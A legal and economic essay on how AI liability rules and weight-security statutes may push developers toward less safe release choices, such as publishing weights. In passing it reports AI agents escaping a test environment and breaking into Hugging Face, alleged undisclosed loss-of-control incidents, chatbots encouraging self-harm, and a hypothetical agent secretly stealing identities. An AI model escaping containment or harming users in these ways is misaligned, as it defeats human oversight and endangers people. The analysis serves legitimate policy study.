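# How liability rules for AI could push developers toward less safe release choices

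## What can AI developers be sued for, and how can they release a model?

Liability rules determine who pays when an AI system hurts someone. In the United States, most of these rules belong to tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people sue whoever caused the injury for money. Judges developed most of it case by case, and each state has its own version. It can apply to new technologies without new legislation. Tort law compensates victims, but it also gives companies a financial reason to take care, and much of the case for holding AI developers liable rests on that incentive. The worry is that a developer can reduce its expected liability without making anyone safer, for example by releasing a model in a form it can no longer monitor. How serious that worry is depends on what victims can sue for and how much control a developer keeps under each way of releasing a model.

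### What a plaintiff has to prove

The ordinary tort claim is negligence, which makes someone liable only for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. The person who sues (the plaintiff) must prove duty, breach, causation and damages.

Duty means that the defendant owed the victim reasonable care. The duty is broad for bodily injury and property damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Developers still contest it. One woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU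 Shooter's Crimes*. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. The developer would owe that consumer no duty of care under established negligence doctrine.

Breach is the failure to take reasonable care. Courts look at expert opinion, earlier cases, safety statutes and industry practice, so skipping a test that competitors routinely run gives the plaintiff strong evidence of breach. The company holds much of the other evidence, and obtaining it costs money, which lowers the settlement a victim can expect and may stop some victims from suing. Ramakrishnan would ease this burden by letting a jury infer carelessness from the model's behavior alone when the malfunction is plain, as when a chatbot urges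 a child toward suicide.

A plaintiff must show that the breach caused the injury. With AI, even noticing the connection can be hard, since someone whose bank password was stolen with a model's help may never learn that a model was involved. Deliberate misuse adds another difficulty because, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse a defendant that could not have foreseen the crime. AI companies warn so publicly about misuse that they will struggle to call it unforeseeable. But some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, and the states may well split over AI in the same way.

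Damages are money awarded to compensate a victim for a loss. A court may add punitive damages to punish and deter especially bad conduct, such as knowingly ignoring a serious danger. For example, a plaintiff might seek punitive damages if a developer launched a companion chatbot even though its own tests had shown the chatbot encouraging distressed teenagers to harm themselves. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that courts have awarded punitive damages in product cases, and a Michigan bill would expressly allow them for minors harmed by companion chatbots.

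### Negligence, strict liability and products liability

In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues illustrated negligence with a hypothetical case. A company's researchers ask a powerful model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company may have to pay if reasonable precautions would have contained the worm. A somewhat similar incident happened in July 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's containment fell short of reasonable care.

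Strict liability makes the defendant pay for the harm it caused, however careful it was. One long-standing form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to society. If a court put the testing of such agents in this class, OpenAI would owe compensation for the break-in even if it had used the best containment available.

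Within weeks of the incident, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, urged courts to take that step because some of the risk remains whatever a developer does. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne similarly argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care cannot remove the danger to outsiders. Case law gives this position only modest support. Courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its possession. Ramakrishnan also objects on policy grounds. A powerful model can benefit people who never pay its developer, and a court can weigh those benefits when it decides what care was reasonable. But a developer that must pay for every harm and cannot charge for every benefit may hold back a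 useful model.

Products liability is the set of rules for harm from defective products that a business sold or distributed commercially. A defect can lie in how the firm made a particular item, in the design all the items share, or in missing or inadequate warnings. Products liability is only partly strict, though people often call it that. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in a newsletter on AI policy, traces a change to 1998, when the American Law Institute published new guidance recommending that judges weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, a test much closer to negligence. Practice still varies by state, and some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over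 the suicide of a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, rely on that expectation. Their claim shows how products liability can help a victim by shifting the jury's attention from the company's behavior to the chatbot's performance.

### The law as of December 2026

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Products liability might apply, but no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. For decades, courts rarely had to decide because software companies disclaimed liability in their terms of use, plaintiffs had trouble tying intangible code to physical injury, and no one was sure what reasonable care in programming required.

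The most important ruling so far came in a chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character A.I. app, its founders and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had started using the app at 14 and had become intensely attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the claims.

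The court held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, but not so far as they arose from the ideas or expressions within it. This was consistent with the principle that courts do not normally treat words, ideas or images as products. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and had its characters imitate human mannerisms. The court relied partly on an earlier Florida decision that had treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product in a suit over a car crash. On negligence, it found that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control by releasing the app to the public, and that this was enough for a duty of care. It was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

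*Garcia* is still a weak precedent. The court was deciding whether the case could proceed, so it had to take the mother's allegations as true. A federal trial court's reading of Florida law does not bind judges elsewhere. The parties then settled, so no jury considered whether the app was defective. However, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* overstates the uncertainty by describing the product question as still open after the ruling. The court answered that question for an app and for claims about the app's design. It had no reason to consider model weights alone, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

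Scholars and legislators are proposing more general rules for when AI counts as a product. Mark Geistfeld of New York University would ask whether the provider has implicitly promised something about the output that a court can check without examining the provider's conduct, according to the abstract of his article in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026). He would treat the output of an AI companion marketed to adolescents like a product, because it comes with an implicit promise that talking to the companion is reasonably safe, and an AI-written short story like a service, because it comes with no promise that the story is true. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would declare chatbots to be consumer products. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that providers could then be liable even if they had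 taken all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in mid-November.

Most of the first suits concern chatbots and self-harm. In February 2026 the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combined claims against OpenAI, including *Raine*; the National Law Review counts twelve. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and supplied information about methods, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. In April a federal judge also refused to throw out a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the argument was about a parallel case in state court, and the judge did not rule on whether OpenAI was at fault. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs,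 announced three more negligence suits against OpenAI. The same month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed her schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The Hugging Face break-in led to a different kind of lawsuit, over harm from models under test. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit sued OpenAI in September 2026, claiming the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits then sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, seeking a court order rather than damages. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. Mills's *California Sues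 OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which it lost control of its systems. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, an old tort that covers unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public. All of these claims remain allegations. A bipartisan group of US senators wants to go further and impose civil and criminal liability when advanced models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

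So far, statutes have done more to require information from developers than to change who is liable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Both acts require developers to report safety incidents and to write safety frameworks, which are plans for managing severe risks and cover matters such as the security of model weights. Violating either act could still help a plaintiff prove negligence, because courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of breach. Two other California laws address liability directly. AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously, and SB 243 lets people sue over certain injuries from companion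 chatbots. Some bills would instead offer developers a safe harbor, meaning protection from some liability if they meet stated conditions.

### Ways to release a model

Whoever has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. The ways of releasing a model differ mainly in who gets them.

| Option | Who can use the model | Can the developer log use? | Can it patch a flaw? | Can it withdraw the model? |
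|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone who downloads the weights | No | Only by publishing a new version, which users may ignore | No |
| Hosted access | Customers and the public, through the developer's servers | Yes | Yes, for all users | Yes, from one user or from everyone |
| Limited access for chosen partners | Selected researchers, companies or agencies | Yes, unless partners hold the weights | Yes, unless partners hold the weights | Yes on its own servers; otherwise it depends on the partners |
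| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the model or a copy gets out |

Developers usually offer the most capable models through hosted access. People use the model through a website such as ChatGPT, or through a programming interface that connects it to other software, while the weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can scan for suspicious requests, require proof of age or profession before unlocking a capability, and close accounts. Customers can often fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes), but they do so on the developer's systems, where staff can watch for attempts to train the safeguards away. All of these measures can fail. Ramakrishnan cites the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found weaknesses in every system it tested, although the best-protected models took more time and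 skill to break.

Open release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. A user with modest technical skill can then remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such tampering but have not yet succeeded. People also often discover the most effective ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release. For example, a chatbot might turn out to sometimes encourage users' suicidal thoughts. A developer that hosts the model and learns of the problem can retrain it, suspend a conversation or direct the user to a crisis service. If the developer has published the weights, it can do none of this for copies already downloaded, and it may never hear of the problem.

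This difference in control after release does not settle whether open release is worse for society overall. Outside researchers often need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and open models allow safety research that hosted ones do not. Open models may also reduce a few large companies' control over the technology. But foreign military and intelligence services can download them as easily as anyone else.

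Limited access lies in between. A developer might give the weights to trusted researchers and a hosted version to everyone else, or let operators of critical infrastructure use a new model first so they can fix weaknesses before attackers get it. Anthropic took the second approach with a powerful recent model. OpenAI lets users who want its models for high-risk cybersecurity work verify their identity, and some security researchers can apply for access by invitation.

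Internal use involves no release. Developers run their strongest models inside the company, chiefly to speed up their own research and to test other models. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access, and the developer can record everything it does. But these safeguards depend on the developer reviewing the records and keeping the model contained. Porcaro recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which by then had already contacted the FBI.

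## How can liability make a developer's choice less safe?

A developer choosing among these ways of releasing a model can count future lawsuits as one of its costs. It can estimate that cost, its expected liability, with a short formula:

expected liability = p × q × min(h, A)

Here p is the chance that the model causes serious harm, and q is the chance that the developer then has to pay for it, through a judgment or a settlement. The last term is the smaller of h, the harm in dollars, and A, the assets and insurance that victims can reach. A limits the payment because a company with $300 million cannot pay $1 billion, even if a court orders it to.

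The formula is a simplification. It treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million, and it leaves out legal fees and bad publicity. Ramakrishnan cites empirical work which found that reputational harm from lawsuits deters companies more effectively than the damages they pay.

### A choice between hosted access and open release

Suppose a developer is deciding how to release a new model. If it hosts the model, there is a 1% chance that the model will cause $1 billion of harm. If it releases the model openly, that chance rises to 2% because users can remove the safeguards, but the developer saves $5 million on servers and monitoring. These figures are invented and ignore the benefits that open models can bring to researchers and others.

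If the developer never has to pay for harm, it prefers open release by $5 million. If it always has to pay in full (q is 100% and A is at least $1 billion), its expected liability is $10 million under hosted access and $20 million under open release. Open release would then save it $5 million but add $10 million in expected liability, so it chooses hosted access and comes out $5 million ahead. Society gains the same amount, because the developer's expected liability equals the expected harm to other people.

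Liability is supposed to work this way, but that depends on q and A being the same for both options, and the release decision can change q. After an attack with an open model, the victims may be unable to show which model the attacker used. Suppose the developer always has to pay for harm from a hosted model but only 40% of the time for harm from an open one. Its expected liability under open release is 2% × 40% × $1 billion, or $8 million, which is $2 million less than under hosted access. Open release also saves $5 million on servers, so liability increases the developer's financial advantage from choosing the more dangerous option from $5 million to $7 million.

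A developer can also lower A. If it released the open model through a separate company with $400 million, and victims could reach no other assets, its expected liability would be 2% × $400 million, again $8 million. It could also keep q low by not running tests that might produce evidence against it. None of these moves makes the model safer. Open release still causes $20 million of harm on average, and other people bear whatever the developer does not pay.

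For some harms, q is close to zero under any liability rule. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and a leading advocate of strict liability for AI, accepts this limit. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines that Meta publishes a model from which Chinese labs learn enough to approach the frontier. OpenAI then feels pressure to hurry and releases a system that hurts people. No court would plausibly make Meta pay for that harm, so Weil thinks open release may need some direct regulation.

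### Weak deterrence and perverse effects

A liability rule can fail by changing developers' behavior too little or by changing it for the worse. The baseline for telling these apart is what the same developers would do without the rule if nothing else changed. Some developers save more than others by publishing their models' weights, so it helps to consider many developers at once. Each one chooses open release if the saving is larger than the extra liability that comes with it.

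| Chance of having to pay (q) | Expected liability, hosted access | Expected liability, open release | Developers choose open release if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both (no liability) | $0 | $0 | saves them anything |
| 100% for both (full liability) | $10 million | $20 million | saves more than $10 million |
| 100% if hosted, 60% if open | $10 million | $12 million | saves more than $2 million |
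| 100% if hosted, 40% if open | $10 million | $8 million | saves anything, or costs less than $2 million extra |

Open release adds $10 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society only if it saves more than $10 million. Under full liability, the developer would choose open release only in that case.

When q is 60% for open release, the rule causes weak deterrence, meaning that it improves behavior by less than the harm would justify. A developer that would save $1 million by publishing offers hosted access instead, whereas without liability it would have published. A developer that would save $5 million still publishes, although full liability would have stopped it.

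At 40%, the rule has a perverse effect, meaning that it makes behavior less safe than it would otherwise be. Without liability, a developer for which open release costs $1 million more than hosting would host the model. With liability, it publishes the weights, because that cuts its expected liability by $2 million. The developer that saves $5 million would have published anyway, so liability strengthens its preference without changing what it does.

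A perverse effect can occur only if the riskier option carries the lower expected liability. In this example, open release is twice as likely to cause harm, so q has to fall by more than half. If open release were ten times as likely to cause harm, q would have to fall by more than nine-tenths. Perverse effects are therefore harder to produce when the difference in risk is large, unless the developer can escape liability almost completely.

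Liability favors the riskier option only if choosing it also reduces what victims can collect. A developer's shortage of money doesn't have this effect by itself. If victims could collect at most $300 million under either option, expected liability would be $3 million for hosted access and $6 million for open release. The $3 million difference would still favor hosted access, but it would be too small to persuade a developer that saves $5 million by choosing open release.

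Since negligence already applies to AI developers, a proposal to replace it with strict liability should be compared with negligence. Strict liability could lead developers to make safer choices than they would with no liability, but less safe choices than they would under negligence.

### Care levels and activity levels

So far we have assumed that the developer will release its model, but it could also release fewer models, or none. The standard economic argument for strict liability concerns that decision. It comes from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. The paper distinguishes the care level, or how cautiously people carry out an activity, from the activity level, or how much of it they do. For example, a driver can protect pedestrians by slowing down or by driving less.

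In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) uses x for what someone spends on care each time they carry out a risky activity, and p(x) for the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. If an accident causes harm h, the total cost to society each time is x + p(x)h, the spending on care plus the expected harm. The spending that minimizes this total is x*.

Under strict liability, the person pays for both the care and the harm, so x* is also the cheapest choice for them. Under negligence, if courts set the standard of reasonable care at x*, someone who spends x* owes nothing after an accident. Spending more would gain them nothing, and spending less would make them liable, raising their total cost from x* to at least x* + p(x*)h. Both rules therefore lead to the same level of care.

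Strict liability and negligence lead to different amounts of activity. Under strict liability, people continue an activity only while the benefit of doing it once more exceeds the cost of care plus the expected harm, x* + p(x*)h. Under negligence, they continue while the benefit exceeds the cost of care alone, x*, because careful people do not pay for the accidents that still happen. They therefore do too much of it. Suppose reasonable care costs an AI developer $2 million per model and leaves a 1% chance of $1 billion in harm. The developer will release any model worth more than $2 million to it under negligence, but only models worth more than $12 million under strict liability. If a model is worth $5 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else, releasing it leaves society $7 million worse off on average, and only strict liability prevents the release.

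The same thing happens through prices. In Shavell's example, every taxi driver is careful, but some pedestrians are still injured. Under negligence, fares do not cover the cost of those injuries, so rides are too cheap and people take too many. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the injuries.

Strict liability gets both care and activity right only when victims cannot affect the risk. Shavell proves that when they can, no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the victim's losses will work perfectly. Injurers and victims each choose the right amount of activity only if they bear the whole loss, and they cannot both bear all of it. The better rule therefore depends on whose activity matters more. Shavell uses this to explain why the law applies strict liability to explosives and wild animals, where the injurer is doing something unusual and the victims are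 going about their normal lives. Someone whose hospital is shut down by an AI-assisted cyberattack is in much the same position as those victims, while a person who uses a chatbot for hours a day has more influence over the risk.

Shavell argues that courts leave the activity level out of reasonable care because they seldom know enough to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. He expected them to include it where the right amount was easy to see. He also pointed out that the problem extends to anything else that courts leave out. If they do not consider how much a company spends on safety research, for example, a careful company will spend too little on it. Weil makes the same point about AI, where nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe and the most valuable precautions may be ones that no one has invented.

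Courts could partly make up for the gap by requiring more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, which would make the activity less attractive. A tax on the activity would be more direct. Courts could also use strict liability more often. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticizes them for reserving it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. That restriction could matter for AI because many people now use it, although only a few companies train frontier models.

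The case for strict liability in Shavell's 1980 model, however, assumes that courts operate without cost and that injurers pay for all the harm they cause. In the formula, this means that q is 100% under strict liability and A is never smaller than h. Shavell's model therefore shows why a developer that always pays would release fewer dangerous AI models, but it doesn't cover a developer that can choose a form of release that makes it harder to sue.

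### Can negligence reach the decision to release?

Weil thinks AI fits Shavell's theory closely. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) compares a negligence suit against a developer with one against an SUV driver who has hit a pedestrian. Courts would consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow about AI. They would check whether the company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

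Weil went further in a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes, arguing that some failures come from emergent model behavior that current science can neither predict nor prevent. A court then cannot identify a precaution the developer failed to take, and "negligence doctrine has no purchase." The developer could still have delayed the release, and strict liability would give it a reason to do so. Weil told Filan (2024), in *28*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that he wants a developer with doubts about a system to hold it back, perhaps for six months, until better tools exist for understanding how it works.

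Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's account of the law. He argues that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining danger can itself be careless, and that calling it careless is more natural than calling it too much activity. Courts have treated similar decisions this way. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

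Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes refuse to consider whether an activity was worth its risks, as they would if a driver took a longer route for the scenery. He attributes this to social custom. People accept the ordinary risks of driving, but they have not accepted that a company may release a dangerous AI system just because its behavior is hard to predict. Juries are also unlikely to separate the choice to do something from the care taken in doing it, as economists do. Under California's standard jury instructions, a person can be negligent by acting or by failing to act, and the test is what a reasonably careful person would have done. A developer that told a jury it released a model despite having no way to reduce the danger might even expose itself to punitive damages.

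In the suits he found over dangerous behavior by AI models, each developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, and none had argued that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. OpenAI, for instance, answered the complaint in *Raine* by saying it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health.

Ramakrishnan argues convincingly that negligence can apply to some decisions to release a model, but his examples do not show that it applies to enough of them. A drug too harmful for anyone to use is an extreme case, and a frontier model with millions of satisfied users will rarely resemble it, even if the model's expected harm is somewhat larger than its benefits. Under Shavell's theory, the developer should hold back that model too. The developers' choice of defense is also weak evidence, since most suits so far concern chatbots and self-harm, where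 a company can point to testing and safeguards. Juries have yet to decide the hard case for Weil's theory, in which a developer took every known precaution and the model it released still did something nobody expected.

Consider a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm after all reasonable precautions, which is an expected harm of $10 million. If Weil is right, q is close to zero and the developer ignores that $10 million when it decides whether to release. If juries would find the release itself careless 30% of the time, the developer counts $3 million. Deterrence is weak in both cases, but a negligence rule that overlooks the decision to release a model does not by itself make release more attractive than it would be without liability.

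The gap Weil describes should also matter less for the choice between hosted access and open release, because the plaintiff can point to hosting as an available precaution and the court can compare the two. A court would find it harder to say that a company should not have built the model, or should have released it a year later.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how hard it is to prove that a developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused an injury. If a developer skipped a safety test and its model then gave someone dangerous advice, the victim would have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it or hold the model back. Weil thinks the opacity of AI models will often make this impossible, which would lower q even for careless developers. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed such requirements before. For example, when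 a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

Their remaining disagreement is about benefits. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability could suppress useful models. This objection points to a gap in Shavell's model, which counts the benefits to sellers and customers but not to outsiders. Weil would reward those benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes, which governments can direct at the most useful kinds of AI. Excusing developers from paying for harm is a less targeted subsidy because it rewards dangerous models along with beneficial ones. But if strict liability is adopted without new subsidies, Ramakrishnan's objection still stands.

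Legislative proposals differ on how far strict liability should go. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Weil helped design a narrower Rhode Island bill, SB 358. It would require the original developer to compensate victims when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. His example is an AI agent that secretly begins stealing identities after a user tells it to start a profitable business. Among scholars, *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against strict liability for AI across the board and for more flexible rules.

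### Formal models of AI regulation that backfires

The examples so far involve a single company, but many AI products involve several. One company trains a general-purpose model and others adapt it, for example for hospitals or banks. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show mathematically how a safety rule for only one of these companies can make the final product less safe.

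In the simplest version of the model, a general developer and one specialist agree on how to share the revenue from a product. The developer first brings the product to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, but each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each improvement costs more than the one before. A regulator may set a minimum safety level for either company, with penalties strict enough that neither breaks the rule.

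In the main numerical example, the developer and the specialist split revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it further to 0.50, and each earns about 0.19. If the regulator requires only the specialist to meet a minimum of 0.49, the developer stops spending on safety because the specialist will have to reach that minimum anyway. The specialist then raises safety to 0.49 on its own, rather than 0.50, and barely breaks even, while the developer's profit rises to about 0.25.

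That is a small loss of safety, but a weaker rule does more damage. With the same numbers, a minimum of 0.38 lowers final safety to 0.38, almost a quarter below the level with no rule. A minimum of 0.50 or more cannot reduce safety, because the product must then be at least as safe as it would be without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will reduce safety in every game of this type in which both companies share the revenue. Rules for both companies can avoid the problem. If the developer has to reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, the final product is twice as safe as with no regulation and both companies earn more. Neither would invest the extra amount without a guarantee that the other would too.

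This is a perverse effect in the full sense because the model compares the same companies with and without regulation. But the model describes safety standards rather than liability, and it includes no victims, lawsuits or limits on what a company can pay. It also assumes that customers pay more for safer products and that each company knows how the other will respond, and these assumptions may not hold for AI. Laufer and colleagues cite two related models. Xu and colleagues add competition between specialists and find that openness can backfire, while Viscusi and Moore study how products liability affects a single firm's choices about safety and innovation.

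A liability rule could have a similar effect if it fell only on the companies that adapt a model, leaving the original developer free to do less about safety. Ordinary tort law offers some protection against this. As Weil explained to Filan, victims could sue every company in the chain, and some states let them collect the full award from any one that is liable. A developer that left safety to its customers would still be at risk if victims could trace the harm to its model and the developer had the money to pay.

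## Do duties to guard model weights encourage developers to publish them?

The developer that chose hosted access has to keep anyone from stealing the weights, as well as pay for servers and monitoring. A thief who copies the weights can misuse the model as freely as someone who downloads an open one, which is a good reason to require developers to guard them. But that requirement makes sense only while the weights are secret, so a developer can end its duty to prevent theft by publishing them.

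Whether a developer would ever gain from this depends on how the law words the duty and on what publication costs.

### What the statutes require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The act sets no minimum level of security, but a company must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

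Because the duty covers only "unreleased" weights, it ends once they are public. The act does not define "unreleased," so a developer might argue that it has also "released" a model that customers use through a website. That reading is weak because the clause is about weights, which those customers never receive, and because the act uses a different word, "deploy," for making a model available to others.

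Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's duty to guard them, and SB 53 adds little in place of that duty. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before deploying a new model, but this applies whether it hosts the model or publishes the weights. The act doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same phrase. The amending bill requires a framework that describes in detail how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed the bill on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

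Two earlier bills limited the duty to models that the developer controlled. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that the amendment replaced, called for reasonable protection of models "within the large developer's control." The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, required reasonable protection, even against sophisticated and well-funded attackers, for the model and all derivatives "controlled by the developer," and it counted exact copies as derivatives. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the bill's shutdown requirement would not reach copies that other people have downloaded, because the developer does not control them. Publishing the weights would therefore have ended most of the duty under these bills too.

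But both bills also banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which SB 1047 defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. Publishing a very dangerous model to avoid the cost of guarding it would therefore have been illegal. The current laws in both states have no such ban, and their security duties end on publication.

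The European Union's AI Act is less explicit. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) and their physical infrastructure. The article contains no exemption for public weights. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions leaks, unauthorized releases and theft, and calls for protection "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle." A regulator would have little reason to make a company keep public weights secret, but it might still expect the company to stop hackers from replacing the official download with a sabotaged version.

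The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to secure a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model until they securely delete its weights or the weights become available for public download. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights, so one company's release can end the duty for rivals' less capable models. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among the signatories but not Meta, which would have to show in some other way that it complies with Article 55.

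Unlike SB 53, the code limits releases. Signatories may put a model on the market only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Their safeguards must suit the way they plan to release the model and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, which is hard to meet with open weights. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

| Law or code | What the developer must secure | Does publication end the duty? | Does it restrict dangerous releases? |
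|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Unreleased weights | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York, from 2027) | Unreleased weights | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act as first passed (replaced) | Models within its control | Largely | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The model and the copies it controls | Largely | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
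| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Models with systemic risk and their infrastructure | The article does not say | It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The same models, unless a public model is more capable | Yes | Yes, if the developer judges the risks unacceptable |

### Negligent storage and the stolen anthrax

SB 53 leaves a developer's other legal duties in place, including the ordinary duty of reasonable care. That duty applies to companies of any size, and victims can sue for their full losses, so breaching it could cost a developer far more than a $1 million penalty. Products liability fits theft poorly because the developer never sold or distributed the stolen copy, so victims would more naturally claim that the developer stored the weights negligently.

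The closest precedent is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case about anthrax. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in October 2001 after inhaling spores sent through the mail. His widow sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax came from a poorly secured Army laboratory in Maryland. The government argued that it had no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory working with ultrahazardous materials owes the public a duty of reasonable care to prevent people from taking and spreading them. The government later settled for $2.5 million.

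A developer's position is similar in the respects that mattered to the court, because it creates something that criminals could use against strangers who cannot secure it. But the court ruled only that the duty existed, under one state's law and for materials that everyone recognizes as deadly. A judge might not put today's models in that class. Stevens's widow would also still have had to prove where the anthrax came from. Investigators had linked the spores to a flask at the Army laboratory through genetic analysis, but the victims of a cyberattack may have no comparable evidence that the attacker used a stolen model.

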